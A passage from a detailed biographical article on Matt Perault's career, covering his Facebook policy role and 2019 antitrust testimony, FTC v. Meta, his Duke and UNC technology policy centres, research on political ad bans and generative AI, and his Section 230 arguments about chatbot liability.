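# Matt Perault's career: from Facebook policy director to head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz

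## Education, early legal work and eight years at Facebook

Matt Perault is an American lawyer and technology policy specialist who has led AI policy since late 2024 at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Silicon Valley venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and lobbies on AI law. From 2011 to 2019 he worked for Facebook, where he became a policy director, a role that involves shaping a company's stance on laws and regulation and presenting it to governments. Between the two jobs he ran technology policy centres at two universities. He has argued about competition, regulation and startups for one of the largest technology companies, as an academic, and for an investor in small companies. The positions he took at Facebook are the baseline for judging whether and how far his views changed with his employer.

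Perault studied political science at Brown University and was in the class of 2002, according to The Brown Daily Herald, the student newspaper. He earned a master's degree in public policy from Duke University in 2008 and also holds a law degree from Harvard. According to the Federation of American Scientists' short biography, *Matt Perault*, he clerked at the US District Court for the District of Columbia, consulted for the World Bank, and served as counsel to the Congressional Oversight Panel before joining Facebook. Congress set up the panel in 2008 to oversee the $700 billion Troubled Asset Relief Program, the Treasury's rescue of banks and other firms during the financial crisis.

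He started at Facebook in 2011, working on policy strategy for Asia, and became head of global policy development in 2013, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. His subjects included competition, law enforcement, surveillance reform and human rights. He also oversaw public policy for the messaging service WhatsApp, the virtual reality company Oculus and Facebook's AI research.

Sources give Perault two titles at Facebook. The chairman who introduced him to Congress in 2019 called him head of global policy development, but Perault then introduced himself as "a director of public policy". The second was probably his rank and the first a description of the team he ran. The Herald printed the first title in 2016, then corrected it to head of the policy development team. Perault left for a post at Duke in 2019, two years before Facebook renamed itself Meta.

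The Herald's article came out of a talk he gave at Brown. He told the paper that his team's goal was to "make sure that governments understand the value of the products" and to prevent constraints that would "limit the scope of innovation". Edward Steinfeld, director of the university's Watson Institute, objected that Facebook expected ordinary users to read hundreds of pages of privacy agreements. Perault acknowledged that the agreements could be long, but said the company wanted to leave privacy choices to its users and avoid being "paternalistic". Three years later, a member of Congress raised a similar objection.

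### The hearing of 16 July 2019

Perault gave his fullest public statement for Facebook under oath, before the antitrust subcommittee of the House Judiciary Committee, at the second in a series of hearings on competition in digital markets. The committee's transcript, *Online Platforms and Market Power, Part 2* (2020), lists three other company witnesses on his panel, from Google, Amazon and Apple. Amazon and Apple sent lawyers who had enforced antitrust law for the government, while Facebook and Google sent members of their policy staff.

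David Cicilline, the Rhode Island Democrat who chaired the hearing, opened by saying that Facebook held over 58 percent of the US social media market and took more than 80 percent of the world's social media revenue. By a count in *The New York Times*, 46 of the 92 companies it had bought were actual or potential competitors, and antitrust enforcers had challenged none of those purchases. Cicilline also said that a "kill zone" around the four companies kept startups from entering their markets. Startup financings had fallen from more than 10,000 in 2015 to just over 6,000 in 2018.

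In his prepared statement, *Testimony of Matt Perault*, Perault (2019) described a market with low barriers to entry. He argued that a new app needs few staff and little capital because a young company can rent computing power instead of building data centres, and app stores give it a worldwide audience at once. He said that users leave products they dislike, and that the average smartphone owner had more than 80 apps and used close to 40 of them every month. He listed rivals in messaging, photo and video sharing and advertising, among them Twitter, Snapchat, Apple, YouTube and Amazon. His best example of a newcomer was TikTok, the Chinese video app, which had passed a billion downloads less than three years after its launch and was the most downloaded iOS app in the world in 2018.

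Perault also said that more than 92 percent of advertising happened off Facebook, a figure that appears to include all advertising, even print and television. He put Facebook's share of online advertising at less than a quarter of new US spending (he left out the word "new" when he spoke at the hearing), while Cicilline's 80 percent covered only social media. All these figures can be true at once. Which one measures Facebook's power depends on what users and advertisers would accept as a substitute for it. Antitrust lawyers call this problem market definition, and the outcome of the later court case depended on it.

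He defended Facebook's acquisitions as good for startups too, with the buyer contributing money, staff and know-how and the startup contributing specialised experience. He wrote that belonging to Facebook had given Instagram and WhatsApp "more opportunity to innovate" than independence could have. That claim is hard to test because nobody can observe what the two would have become alone. He said Facebook helped small companies in other ways too. More than seven million businesses advertised on it each month, many of them too small to afford print or television. Facebook also gave away PyTorch, its software for building AI systems, "lowering the barrier for other companies to create AI technology". He presented Facebook as a buyer, supplier or advertising channel for small companies, and hardly ever as a threat to them.

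Perault asked for "a more active role for governments" and said Facebook would welcome an updated framework of rules to address problems such as terrorism, misinformation, hate speech and harassment. In his answers to members, he added privacy and the transfer of data between services to that list. He proposed no limit on mergers or company size, and wrote that size was "an asset" because it let Facebook put 30,000 people to work on safety.

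Kelly Armstrong, a North Dakota Republican, said that all the companies at the table could cope with new rules, but that when Congress goes after big bad actors it often makes things harder for startups. He then asked whether Facebook put venture capital into startups, and Perault said that to his understanding it did not. Perault did not address the effect of regulation on startups, which he had not raised earlier either.

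### Jayapal, Johnson and Neguse

Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, asked whether Facebook devoted any resources to identifying promising startups or innovative apps that it did not own. "Not to my knowledge, no," Perault replied. When she pressed him, he said the company did spend resources on "understanding the competitive landscape in which we operate" and bought companies that would help it innovate. He gave the example of Oculus, which he said had brought a product to market only after Facebook bought it.

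Jayapal also cited tbh, a polling app that Facebook bought and closed after eight months, and Moves, another app it bought and closed. Perault answered that some acquisitions don't work, and that the company may then discontinue a product out of "legitimate business judgment". Jayapal acknowledged that the parallel was not exact but compared the closures to killer acquisitions, a term from a 2018 Yale study of the drug industry for deals in which a company buys a smaller firm and shuts down a project that might have competed with its own.

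Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat, asked when Facebook had last changed its terms and conditions. Perault said the company evaluated them regularly and, when Johnson repeated the question, "We are constantly changing our terms and conditions". Johnson asked how many times they had changed in the past year, suggesting ten or twenty, and Perault said he did not have the data. Johnson was making Steinfeld's complaint and adding an argument about market power. In his view, users who had spent months building a network of friends on Facebook had to accept new terms because no comparable network existed.

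Perault denied that users lacked alternatives. He said many of Facebook's competitors were sitting at the table with him, though he conceded that there "may not be an identical competitor to Facebook". Johnson also asked why a company that told users they owned their data had kept them from transferring it to rivals such as Twitter and Vine. Perault replied that users could download their information and take it elsewhere. He added that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had called for regulation of data transfers because they raise technical and privacy problems.

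Joe Neguse, a Colorado Democrat, asked Perault whether Facebook was a monopoly. Perault replied, "No, Congressman, it is not." Neguse then went through a ranking of the world's social networks by active users. Facebook was first, and the company also owned WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger and Instagram, which ranked third, fourth and sixth.

Neguse also had a document containing an old Facebook rule for outside developers, who build apps that connect to its network. An inquiry by the British Parliament had made the rule public about eight months earlier. It read, in part, "don't replicate core functionality that Facebook already provides". Perault confirmed that Facebook had once had this rule but had since dropped it. He said the platform existed for "complementary innovation" and that its rules balanced the user's experience, privacy and "our investment in our products". Neguse answered that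 Facebook had welcomed competing apps under an even earlier policy, before it introduced this rule.

This exchange hurt Perault's case more than the other two did. Cheap cloud computing and app stores help a newcomer less if the largest network can cut off any app that resembles its own, and Perault had just said that protecting Facebook's products was one reason for its rules.

Outside experts spoke next. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, said the companies' testimony had been "almost like a fantasy zone". He said Facebook had trouble naming its competitors because it had bought them. That was unfair to Perault's opening statement, which named nine, but it fitted his answer to Johnson well enough. Wu also urged the subcommittee to obtain an email in which, according to press reports, Zuckerberg had described the Instagram purchase as a way to eliminate a potential rival. Fiona Scott Morton,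 a Yale economist, wanted Congress to reverse the burden of proof, so that a dominant company could buy a young competitor only after proving to a court that consumers would benefit. Under that rule, Facebook would have needed evidence for Perault's argument about Instagram and WhatsApp before buying them.

### Cicilline's complaint and Facebook's letter

A week after the hearing, Cicilline wrote to Google, Facebook and Amazon, but not Apple, to ask for complete answers. In his office's press release, *Cicilline Criticizes Tech Firms for Evasive Testimony, Requests Answers to Questions*, he said he was "deeply troubled by the evasive, incomplete, or misleading answers" that members had received. He offered three possible explanations: the witnesses had prepared badly, they had deliberately evaded questions, or the companies had sent the wrong people. Armstrong, from the opposing party, had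 also shown some impatience at the hearing. He ended his questioning by asking the companies to be more forthright, and remarked that they could have predicted about half of the questions.

Facebook (2019) replied on 26 July in a letter from Kevin Martin, its vice president for US public policy. The company did not answer Jayapal's question with an explicit yes or no, but its reply was in substance a yes. It wrote that it "closely follows commercial developments in its industry" using outside data services and Onavo, a mobile analytics company it owned. It added that its Corporate Development programme evaluated partnerships or transactions with other companies from time to time, "including startups, platforms and other apps".

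Perault had qualified his answer with "to my knowledge", and his follow-up about the competitive landscape was more accurate, so the letter does not prove that he made a false statement. But it does make his first answer hard to explain. Facebook wrote in the same letter that he "works extensively on online competition" and routinely briefs regulators and members of Congress about it. Someone in that job could be expected to know that his company tracked the rise of other apps and looked at startups to buy.

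His answer to Johnson erred in the opposite direction. Facebook had last updated its terms on 19 April 2018, nearly fifteen months before the hearing, and had announced in June that a new version would take effect on 31 July. The correct answer to "how many times over the last year" was therefore none, which would have helped Facebook. Johnson was reading from a report by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center that criticised platforms for terms that are unclear and "constantly changing", and Perault had just agreed with the second criticism in almost the same words. Poor preparation explains this better than evasion does. The letter did confirm a smaller point he had made to Armstrong, that Facebook had no venture capital fund.

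Perault later said in a Sanford School profile that he was grateful for the chance to explain Facebook's perspective, but that it was hard to work out good policy in debates that were "very political, very reactive and very angry".

### FTC v. Meta

At the end of 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal antitrust law, sued Facebook over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The agency had allowed both purchases years earlier. The suit required a judge to consider Perault's central claim, that Facebook faced fierce competition. The company, by then called Meta, won on 18 November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025).

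*Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the opinion from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, deals mostly with market definition. The FTC argued for a market in "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family, that included only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and the little-used MeWe. Meta wanted to include TikTok and YouTube. Judge James Boasberg considered what people do when one of these apps costs more to use or disappears, and he had evidence from several experiments.

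The one he trusted most was by John List, an economist testifying for Meta. List tracked the phone use of 6,000 people for four weeks. He then paid a randomly chosen group $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram, and tracked where that time went. To account for some apps' popularity, he compared each app's share of the freed time with its share of the person's time before the payments began. Among people who cut their time on Instagram, TikTok gained the most by this measure, with 2.7 times its earlier share, followed by YouTube at 2.5 and Facebook at 2.4.

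India's 2020 ban on TikTok was a larger-scale test. Nine months later, Indians were spending over 60 percent more time on Facebook, while time spent there in a weighted group of comparison countries had not changed. When TikTok was unavailable in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, Instagram use rose by 58 or 72 percent, depending on the measurement.

Meta's share of the time people spent was about 30 percent when the market included TikTok and YouTube, far too little for a monopoly. The FTC's own expert, Scott Hemphill, calculated a share of 54 percent without YouTube, which Boasberg also thought too low. Boasberg wrote that TikTok alone "defeats the FTC's case". He also doubted the neutrality of Hemphill, who had pressed the FTC to investigate before it hired him, with a presentation he had prepared with Tim Wu and Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes.

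The ruling partly supports Perault's testimony. Some of the evidence dates from 2019, the year he testified, when the company estimated that TikTok accounted for almost a quarter of Instagram's year-over-year loss in user time, which suggests he had identified the right rival. But Boasberg read the law as requiring the FTC to prove a monopoly at the time of trial, and he accepted that the social networking apps "may have been a market unto themselves" in 2020, or when Facebook bought Instagram and WhatsApp. He did not find that Facebook lacked monopoly power in July 2019. He also did not decide whether the acquisitions had harmed competition, so Perault's defence of them remains untested.

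The FTC has appealed the ruling. In January, Bloomberg Government's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026) quoted the agency's spokesman as saying that Meta's market power "was on full display for everyone to see in 2020". In a statement carried by SpaceDaily, Meta welcomed the ruling's recognition of "the fierce competition we face". Perault had likewise told the subcommittee, "We face fierce competition".

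The appeal is mainly about which year the judge should have considered. Koenig (2026), in *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*, reported that the agency argues he should have assessed whether Meta had a monopoly at the time of the FTC's lawsuit, not at the time of the trial. If the appeals court agrees, the relevant date will be within a year and a half of Perault's testimony, when TikTok had 93 million monthly users in the United States, compared with more than 170 million in 2025. More than two dozen state attorneys general have backed the FTC, and the US Chamber of Commerce has sided with Meta, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) reported that Meta told the court in August that friends' posts now make up less than 15 percent of what people see in Facebook's news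 feed. In early October, the FTC was still asking the court to reinstate the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

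## Running technology policy centres at Duke and UNC

Perault started at Duke in October 2019, three months after the congressional hearing. He explained the move that December in a Duke Today interview, *Tackling Technology's Unintended Consequences*. He said he had seen at Facebook how politics kept people from working together on "smart regulation of the tech sector", and he thought a university was a good place to do that work. He wanted to write detailed proposals that dealt with people's concerns while "leaving sufficient room for innovation". He had described his Facebook team's job in similar terms in 2016.

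His new Center on Science & Technology Policy had two parent organisations, the Sanford School and the Duke Initiative for Science & Society, and he held a joint appointment in both. The centre sat within the Initiative and continued its work on SciPol.org, a website that tracked legislation, regulation and court judgments, according to the Initiative's *Duke Launches Center to Explore Science and Technology Policy*. Perault was an associate professor of the practice, a teaching post for people whose standing comes more from professional work than from academic research.

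Perault taught students the kind of policy work he had done at Facebook. They were to give mock testimony to a legislative committee, sit on panels and draft position papers. He had already used mock panels in a social media course he taught at Duke in 2015, while working for Facebook. He told Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy that he wanted students to reach "80 percent of excellent in three hours" instead of 99 percent in six weeks. That is good training for a policy office, though an odd standard for a research centre. The centre itself mostly produced quick work in its first year and a half. Its publication list, the Duke Initiative for Science & Society's *Center on Science & Technology Policy Publication Archives*, has 37 entries from October 2019 to June 2021. Most are opinion articles and press appearances, and the first entry labelled as a policy brief from the centre dates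 from March 2021.

Perault also hosted a podcast, *TBD: Technology by Design*. He planned one episode on the technology "cold war" between the United States and China, and another on a nut butter company in Durham, North Carolina, that used technology to find customers elsewhere in the country. The second topic overlapped with his testimony about small advertisers that July.

As a professor, he made the same arguments about competition that he had made for Facebook. In an interview for Brown Political Review's *BPR Interviews* during his first months at Duke, he said there was "far more competitiveness in the tech sector than many people seem to believe". He estimated that Google had about 35 percent of digital advertising and Facebook about 25 percent, and said this did not justify breaking up either company because the two competed with each other. He suggested that anyone worried about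 concentration might look first at pharmaceuticals, beer or airlines. He repeated points from his testimony about TikTok and the size of Facebook's safety staff. He also said that many small businesses did not comply with the European Union's data protection law, so smaller companies might not protect privacy better than large ones. But he saw "a lot of room" for stronger proposals to regulate technology companies, and said he most wanted to develop them at Duke.

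### The 2020 bans on political ads

The centre's most substantial project examined Facebook's and Google's restrictions on political ads around the 2020 US election. Facebook accepted no new political ads in the last week before the election. Both companies then refused all political ads from 4 November until mid-December, during the campaign for two Senate runoffs in Georgia. Until shortly before this ban, the two had received more than 77 percent of all spending on digital political ads.

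Perault worked on the project with J. Scott Babwah Brennen, the centre's senior research associate. In March 2021, their *Breaking Blackout Black Boxes* explained why the effects of the bans were hard to measure. Campaigns must report their spending to the Federal Election Commission, but in the last month they sent an estimated 94 percent of their advertising money through consultancies, and the law does not require them to report how the consultancies spent it. Brennen and Perault asked for a rule requiring campaigns to disclose this, and wanted Congress to consider requiring all major types of digital ad seller to keep public archives of political ads.

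Four months later, Brennen and Perault (2021) asked whether the bans had worked. They interviewed 22 people, mainly strategists, campaign staff and candidates, and compared their accounts with FEC records and the platforms' ad archives. For Facebook, they compared the main candidates' ads in 2018 and 2020 in a random tenth of House districts. The campaigns spent about $30,000 more than in 2018 in the week before Facebook's ban and about $160,000 less in the final week, so the earlier spending offset only part of the drop.

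Facebook said that its ban would give fact-checkers and journalists time to examine the ads. Brennen and Perault searched an archive of fact checks from the last month of the campaign and found only nine that mentioned ads, none of them about an ad on Facebook. This is good evidence that the checking Facebook had promised hardly took place. It does not show how many false ads the ban kept out, and they say they did not assess the accuracy of any ads. In their summary they report only "little evidence" that the bans reduced the impact of misinformation, but near the end they write that the bans had "minimal impact" on its spread, which their data cannot establish. The headline of Hendrix's (2021) news report, *Facebook, Google Political Ad Bans Not Effective, Researchers Say*, was stronger than his text, which described the bans as "not necessarily effective".

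The paper's finding that the bans probably hurt poor campaigns more than rich ones was better supported. Rich campaigns could make spare ads in advance and pay consultants to follow the rules. The paper's example of a vulnerable candidate was Wally White, a Democrat who ran for the North Carolina Senate with $19,287 against an incumbent who had raised $2,094,345. It put White's total at "just over 9%" of his opponent's, but the correct figure was under 1 percent, so the error understated the paper's own case. White got his ads approved because a non-profit group warned him about Facebook's deadline, which he said he could have missed on his own.

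They also concluded that the bans probably hurt Democrats more than Republicans, though with little effect on election results. Democrats in their sample spent 43 percent more on Facebook ads in 2020, and Democratic candidates for federal office depended more on small donations. They interviewed thirteen Democrats and only six Republicans, which could have biased the answers. But a Republican strategist agreed with the conclusion, because Republicans could still reach their older voters by phone, television and post.

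Brennen and Perault recommended that platforms allow political ads in the 2022 midterm elections and announce any changes to their rules at least six months before election day. They wanted platforms to study the likely effects of a new policy beforehand and publish a review afterwards, and to hold paid content to at least the same standards as ordinary posts. They also asked Congress to make it a crime to spread misinformation intended to stop people from voting.

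Two of the proposals are relevant to Perault's later work for startups. The authors asked the FEC for clearer guidance so that smaller platforms could run political ads at less legal risk, and they wanted the impact studies to be flexible enough for companies with few staff. Perault had made no such argument for small companies at the 2019 hearing, and in the Brown interview he had mentioned their trouble with regulation only as a reason not to break up large companies.

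He had also opposed ad bans before the study began. In November 2019 he and a UNC colleague published an article in *The New York Times* on fixing political ads without banning them, and he told Brown Political Review that he found solutions like Twitter's ban "troubling". The author note in the July brief lists his Duke posts but not his eight years at Facebook, one of the two companies under study. Even so, the brief is critical of Facebook, quoting strategists who called the ban a "publicity stunt" and its launch "horrible", and a consultant who estimated that Facebook had failed to approve or reactivate as many as 70 percent of their agency's ads.

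### The Center on Technology Policy at UNC

Perault moved to the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill between July 2021, when the brief still listed him at Duke, and April 2022. Competition Policy International's undated biography, *Matthew Perault*, lists him as a professor of the practice at UNC but mentions no centre, so he probably arrived before UNC's centre opened.

The Center on Technology Policy opened on 21 April 2022 in UNC's School of Information and Library Science. Perault was its first director, though the university does not call him its founder. He said in UNC-Chapel Hill's *New Carolina center to craft public policy for a better internet* that he wanted the centre to offer "an affirmative vision for public policy". The centre's *About the Center on Technology Policy* lists three staff: Perault, an executive assistant, and Brennen, who had come with Perault from Duke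 to lead work on online expression. Students could take part in research, policy briefs and events.

The centre's first publication was a guide for state lawmakers on regulating online content, and its first public event, held eight days after it opened, covered the same subject. According to the UNC Center for Media Law and Policy's *New UNC Center on Technology Policy*, the panel included a member of Virginia's House of Delegates, a UNC law professor and speakers from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, and NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies.

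Perault and Brennen returned to political advertising in December 2023 with a report on generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. *The new political ad machine* (Brennen and Perault, 2024) lists four common fears about using this software in campaign ads: more deceptive ads, more realistic ones, ads better tailored to small groups of voters, and more bias. Brennen and Perault reviewed existing research on political ads, online misinformation and bias in AI models to see which fears it supported, but this time collected no new data.

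They concluded that people often overstate how far political ads and online misinformation change minds. Ads probably have more effect on whether people vote or donate. They worried more about local and other minor races, where voters know less about the candidates and few journalists are watching. They also worried more about AI models that reproduce racial, gender and national bias. They doubted that watermarks on AI content or disclaimers on ads would help much. They acknowledged large gaps in the research, most of which was about older kinds of advertising.

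Perault and Brennen (2023) made ten recommendations in *A policy framework to govern the use of generative AI in political ads*, five on harm to elections and five on gathering more information. They asked lawmakers to outlaw voter suppression, fund civil rights enforcement and digital literacy programmes, and publish more accurate information about local races. They wanted the Federal Election Commission to advise campaigns on bias. For the longer term, they proposed studies of AI ads and legal liability, trials of possible remedies, public archives of political ads and fuller reports on what campaigns' vendors spend. Campaigns would also have to file copies of their ads with their financial reports, according to Pluribus News.

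Perault and Brennen based the first group on the view that policy should "target electoral harms, not technologies", because it makes little difference whether someone made a deceptive image with AI or Photoshop. This is an argument for regulating use, which means applying the law to harmful acts done with AI instead of placing duties on the companies that build it. The argument matters for the rest of Perault's career, though he made it only about political ads, about a year before he joined a16z.

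Later, at New York University, Brennen produced new evidence on disclaimers. Viewers found ads less trustworthy when they were labelled as made by AI, according to AAPC's *October 17, 2024 Advocacy News* (2024), a newsletter for political consultants. Labels may therefore penalise honest campaigns that use AI.

By the time of that newsletter, Brennen was already directing a centre at New York University that was also called the Center on Technology Policy. UNC does not appear to have announced what happened to its own centre. The shared name and Brennen's move suggest that much of the work moved to New York, where the new centre continued to follow state law. It counted 238 technology bills passed by state legislatures in 2024 and 345 in 2025, according to *Scott Babwah Brennen*, published by NYU's CSMaP. Perault became a senior fellow at the NYU centre and a board member of the North Carolina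 Institute of Technology Policy. His biography at George Mason University's National Security Institute lists both roles alongside his job at a16z.

### Outside work and donors

Perault also worked as a consultant while he ran the UNC centre. The centre's website mentioned this work without naming a firm, but his author note in Perault and Brennen, *U.S. Regulation Governing Digital Political Ads Is Broken* (November 2022), named Open Water Strategies. Neither source names his clients. He was also a member of the International Advisory Council of APCO, a public affairs consulting firm. APCO's *Matthew Perault* gives his Duke title, so he probably held the role while he was there, but it does not describe his duties or any pay.

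The public record does not show who funded the Duke centre. Duke's launch announcements and the two briefs on political ads name no donors, but that does not establish whether companies paid for the work.

UNC published a list of the eleven donors the centre had when it opened: Amazon, Apple, a Cisco fund, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, Zoom and the Knight, Charles Koch and Tides foundations. Eight were technology companies or company funds, including all four companies that had testified at the 2019 hearing. The university gave no amounts, so the list does not show how much the centre depended on any one donor, including Meta, Perault's former employer.

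Critics of such gifts worry that a university will hesitate to offend a company that pays for its research. *New Database* (2023), from the watchdog group Campaign for Accountability, identified more than 100 American colleges and universities that had received money from Meta or Mark Zuckerberg's philanthropy. Some gifts were large enough to support whole programmes, and the group's Tech Transparency Project said this gave Zuckerberg "powerful potential leverage". Marketplace's *Is Big Tech using philanthropy to influence universities* (2024) reported a more commercial complaint, that companies use grants to make schools dependent on their products.

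The UNC centre addressed the concern about influence in an ethics statement. It said that the substance of its work was independent of its funders, that it took no money tied to "promised policy positions, statements, or advocacy", and that it disclosed all donors on its website "bi-annually". It also worked with a university office responsible for institutional integrity. These rules cover explicit deals with donors but do less about indirect pressure, since a donor can stop giving without having asked for anything.

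It is very hard to establish whether money changed anyone's conclusions. The watchdog Tech Transparency Project conceded this in *Google-Funded Speakers Dominate Policy Conferences*, which examined research presented at an FTC privacy conference. The group called disclosure the usual safeguard and complained that all but two of the papers lacked it. When the UNC centre opened, it disclosed at least the names of its donors.

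Several of those donors had a stake in the 2023 report, because Google, Meta and Microsoft all build generative AI and would have had to comply with a law requiring watermarks on everything it produces. But Perault had opposed broad restrictions on political ads since 2019, before the UNC centre existed, so its donors cannot have given him that view. They may have supported the centre because its director already held views they liked, and a rule against promising donors particular policy positions would not prevent that.

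## Writing for Lawfare and other outlets

Perault also wrote for publications outside his universities, usually as sole author. He is most closely tied to Lawfare, an online magazine on law, national security and technology that the Lawfare Institute publishes in cooperation with Brookings, a Washington think tank. His Lawfare contributor page lists him as a contributing editor, which at most magazines means a regular outside writer with a main job elsewhere. He has written there mainly about the law of online speech, especially who is liable for text that software generates.

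### Section 230 and ChatGPT

In February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Perault (2023) argued in *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT* that companies offering such chatbots would lack the legal protection under which websites and social networks had grown. Section 230, part of a 1996 US law, protects online services from most liability for content that others supply. If a user posts a libel on a website, the victim can sue the user but not the website.

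To invoke the statute successfully, a company must show three things. It must provide or use an "interactive computer service", such as a website or search engine. The plaintiff must be trying to hold it liable as the publisher or speaker of the content. And someone else, an "information content provider" in the statute's terms, must have supplied that content.

Perault expected chatbots to fail on the third. The statute defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information", so a company can lose protection by helping to develop content, even if someone else started it. Perault found it hard to imagine a court ruling that a chatbot had no part in developing text it drafted at a user's request. Twitter, by contrast, doesn't draft its users' tweets, and most Google results only point to existing pages. He thought a company might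 keep its protection if it used the same technology only to rank search results or to highlight a passage in one.

Suppose a website falsely states that a dentist has a conviction for fraud, and a search engine lists the page and quotes the sentence under the link. The answer to all three questions is yes because the website wrote the sentence, so the dentist can sue the website but not the search engine. Now suppose that no such page exists, but when someone asks a chatbot about the dentist, it composes a sentence about a fraud conviction. The user supplied only a question, and no third party wrote the claim. On Perault's reading, the chatbot's maker is not protected, though the dentist would still have to prove defamation. The case is harder when a chatbot summarises a page that does contain the falsehood. Perault considered summaries unprotected and highlighted quotations protected.

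Perault accepted that liability would push engineers to prevent harmful output, such as instructions for building a bomb. But he feared that companies would also keep chatbots out of some products, restrict them to vetted users or block lawful speech to avoid liability. They might also have to alter their products state by state. Because small companies could not afford the legal costs that Google and Microsoft could, he thought it "reasonable to assume" that there would be fewer startups and a more concentrated industry. He made this argument nearly two years before he joined a16z.

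Perault considered two ways of amending Section 230. Congress could delete the words "in part", which would widen protection for every online platform, or it could exempt language models from the definition of a content provider, which he thought too generous to their makers. He preferred a separate law giving chatbot companies narrow immunity for two years. They would remain liable in some cases, such as when they actively took part in federal crimes. Companies could share data with researchers under legal protection, and publicly funded committees of technologists, academics and community groups would study the effects and advise Congress on permanent rules. He said none of these options was politically likely. If Congress did nothing, he wanted researchers to measure the negative effects of its inaction.

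Unlike most requests for immunity, the proposal was a policy experiment with an end date and a plan for collecting evidence. It would have protected Google and Microsoft as well as startups. Perault gave no data for his prediction about small companies, and the large ones did not hold back as he feared. Google, for example, now puts AI-written summaries at the top of its search results without such immunity.

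### Miers and other critics

Jess Miers, a lawyer at the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, made the most developed case against his reading of the statute in the 2023 Techdirt article *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*. She relied on a Ninth Circuit case about Roommates.com, a flatmate-finding service. The court held that a website becomes a content provider only if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com lost protection for menus that made users answer potentially discriminatory questions, but kept it for a blank box where they could write anything. Miers compared ChatGPT to the blank box, because it produces nothing until a user types something and its maker doesn't encourage unlawful requests.

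She also cited precedents on automated text. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, the Sixth Circuit protected the snippets that Google generates to summarise search results, and another court extended that protection to autocomplete suggestions. She argued that if ChatGPT only rearranges material from the web, its answers deserve the same protection.

The comparison works best for a faithful summary of someone else's page. It fails for the invented conviction because there was no original statement to rearrange. In the comments under her article, Miers conceded that the remixing argument was not her strongest and relied more on the idea that the user creates the content by asking for it. That may be right about a user who asks for a libel, but it is much less convincing about one who asks an innocent question.

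Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote the statute, agreed with Perault about its meaning. Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, also agreed but opposed his remedy, arguing that companies should pay for the harms they create and that nobody had yet justified special immunity for language models. Immunity would also work differently for chatbots than for social networks, because a person defamed by a chatbot often has no human author to sue instead. Miers disagreed with Perault about the law but shared his fears about lawsuits and quoted him on them at length.

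### What the courts have decided

Courts have so far favoured Perault's reading, though mostly in early rulings or in cases where the company never invoked the statute. The clearest American decision came in March 2026, in a case about fraudulent Facebook ads for Chinese penny stocks. The investors alleged that Meta's advertising software had used AI to write some of the false text, and Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He wrote that scammers had supplied the idea, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". On the same day he dismissed a similar suit, *Suddeth v. Meta*, whose plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' ads. Goldman (2026) wrote in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that one could read the first ruling to mean that the statute does not cover new material from a model.

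The investors lost even though the legal shield did not protect Meta. In June Seeborg held that if Meta had helped to write the ads, the suit was about false statements in the sale of securities, and federal law bars bringing such suits under state law.

Defamation suits have centered on other questions. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host about whom ChatGPT had produced false statements. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that no reasonable person would have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings, and that OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors showed it was not negligent. In July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to proceed against Google over 22 statements by its AI products, including false claims of sexual assault. Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, listed Google's three grounds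 for dismissal, which did not include Section 230: that Starbuck had not shown damages, publication to others, or "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were.

The chatbot company Character.AI did not invoke it either when families sued over harm to their children. One expert told Fortune (2025) that this was "kind of a recognition" that the defence was probably invalid. A company may leave out a defence for tactical reasons, so the omission is weaker evidence than a ruling.

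A German court has ruled on something close to the hard case. Google's AI summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams by confusing them with other companies, and the court temporarily barred Google from repeating the claims. Glyn Moody reported in Techdirt that the court treated the summaries as Google's own content because they contained connections found in none of the linked sources. German law has no bearing on Section 230, but the court drew much the same distinction as Perault between pointing to a statement and composing one.

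Even a company that qualifies for protection under Section 230, the American law, may now get less from it. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Silicon Valley, ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick objected in Techdirt that the statute's main benefit had been to end bad cases early. Perault's case for temporary immunity depended on that benefit, because he worried about the cost of long lawsuits even for companies that would win them.

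### Big companies' investments in AI startups

Perault wrote about startups again in *The Deals That Will Hamper Competition in AI Markets*, an article for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. The article calls the August 2024 court ruling against Google's search monopoly "recent" and lists Perault's post at UNC, so he wrote it at most a few months before he joined a16z.

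Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon had invested in Anthropic. The FTC was studying these deals, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority was investigating them, and the European Commission was watching Microsoft and OpenAI after deciding that their partnership was not a merger. Perault saw little sign of harm. Google and Meta had hurried to release their own models in response to ChatGPT, and users could ask several chatbots the same question and compare the answers. Meta gave its Llama models away, which helped developers with little money. The investments had funded two strong rivals to the investors' own products, and because of Anthropic's deals, the leading models did not all depend on Microsoft's cloud.

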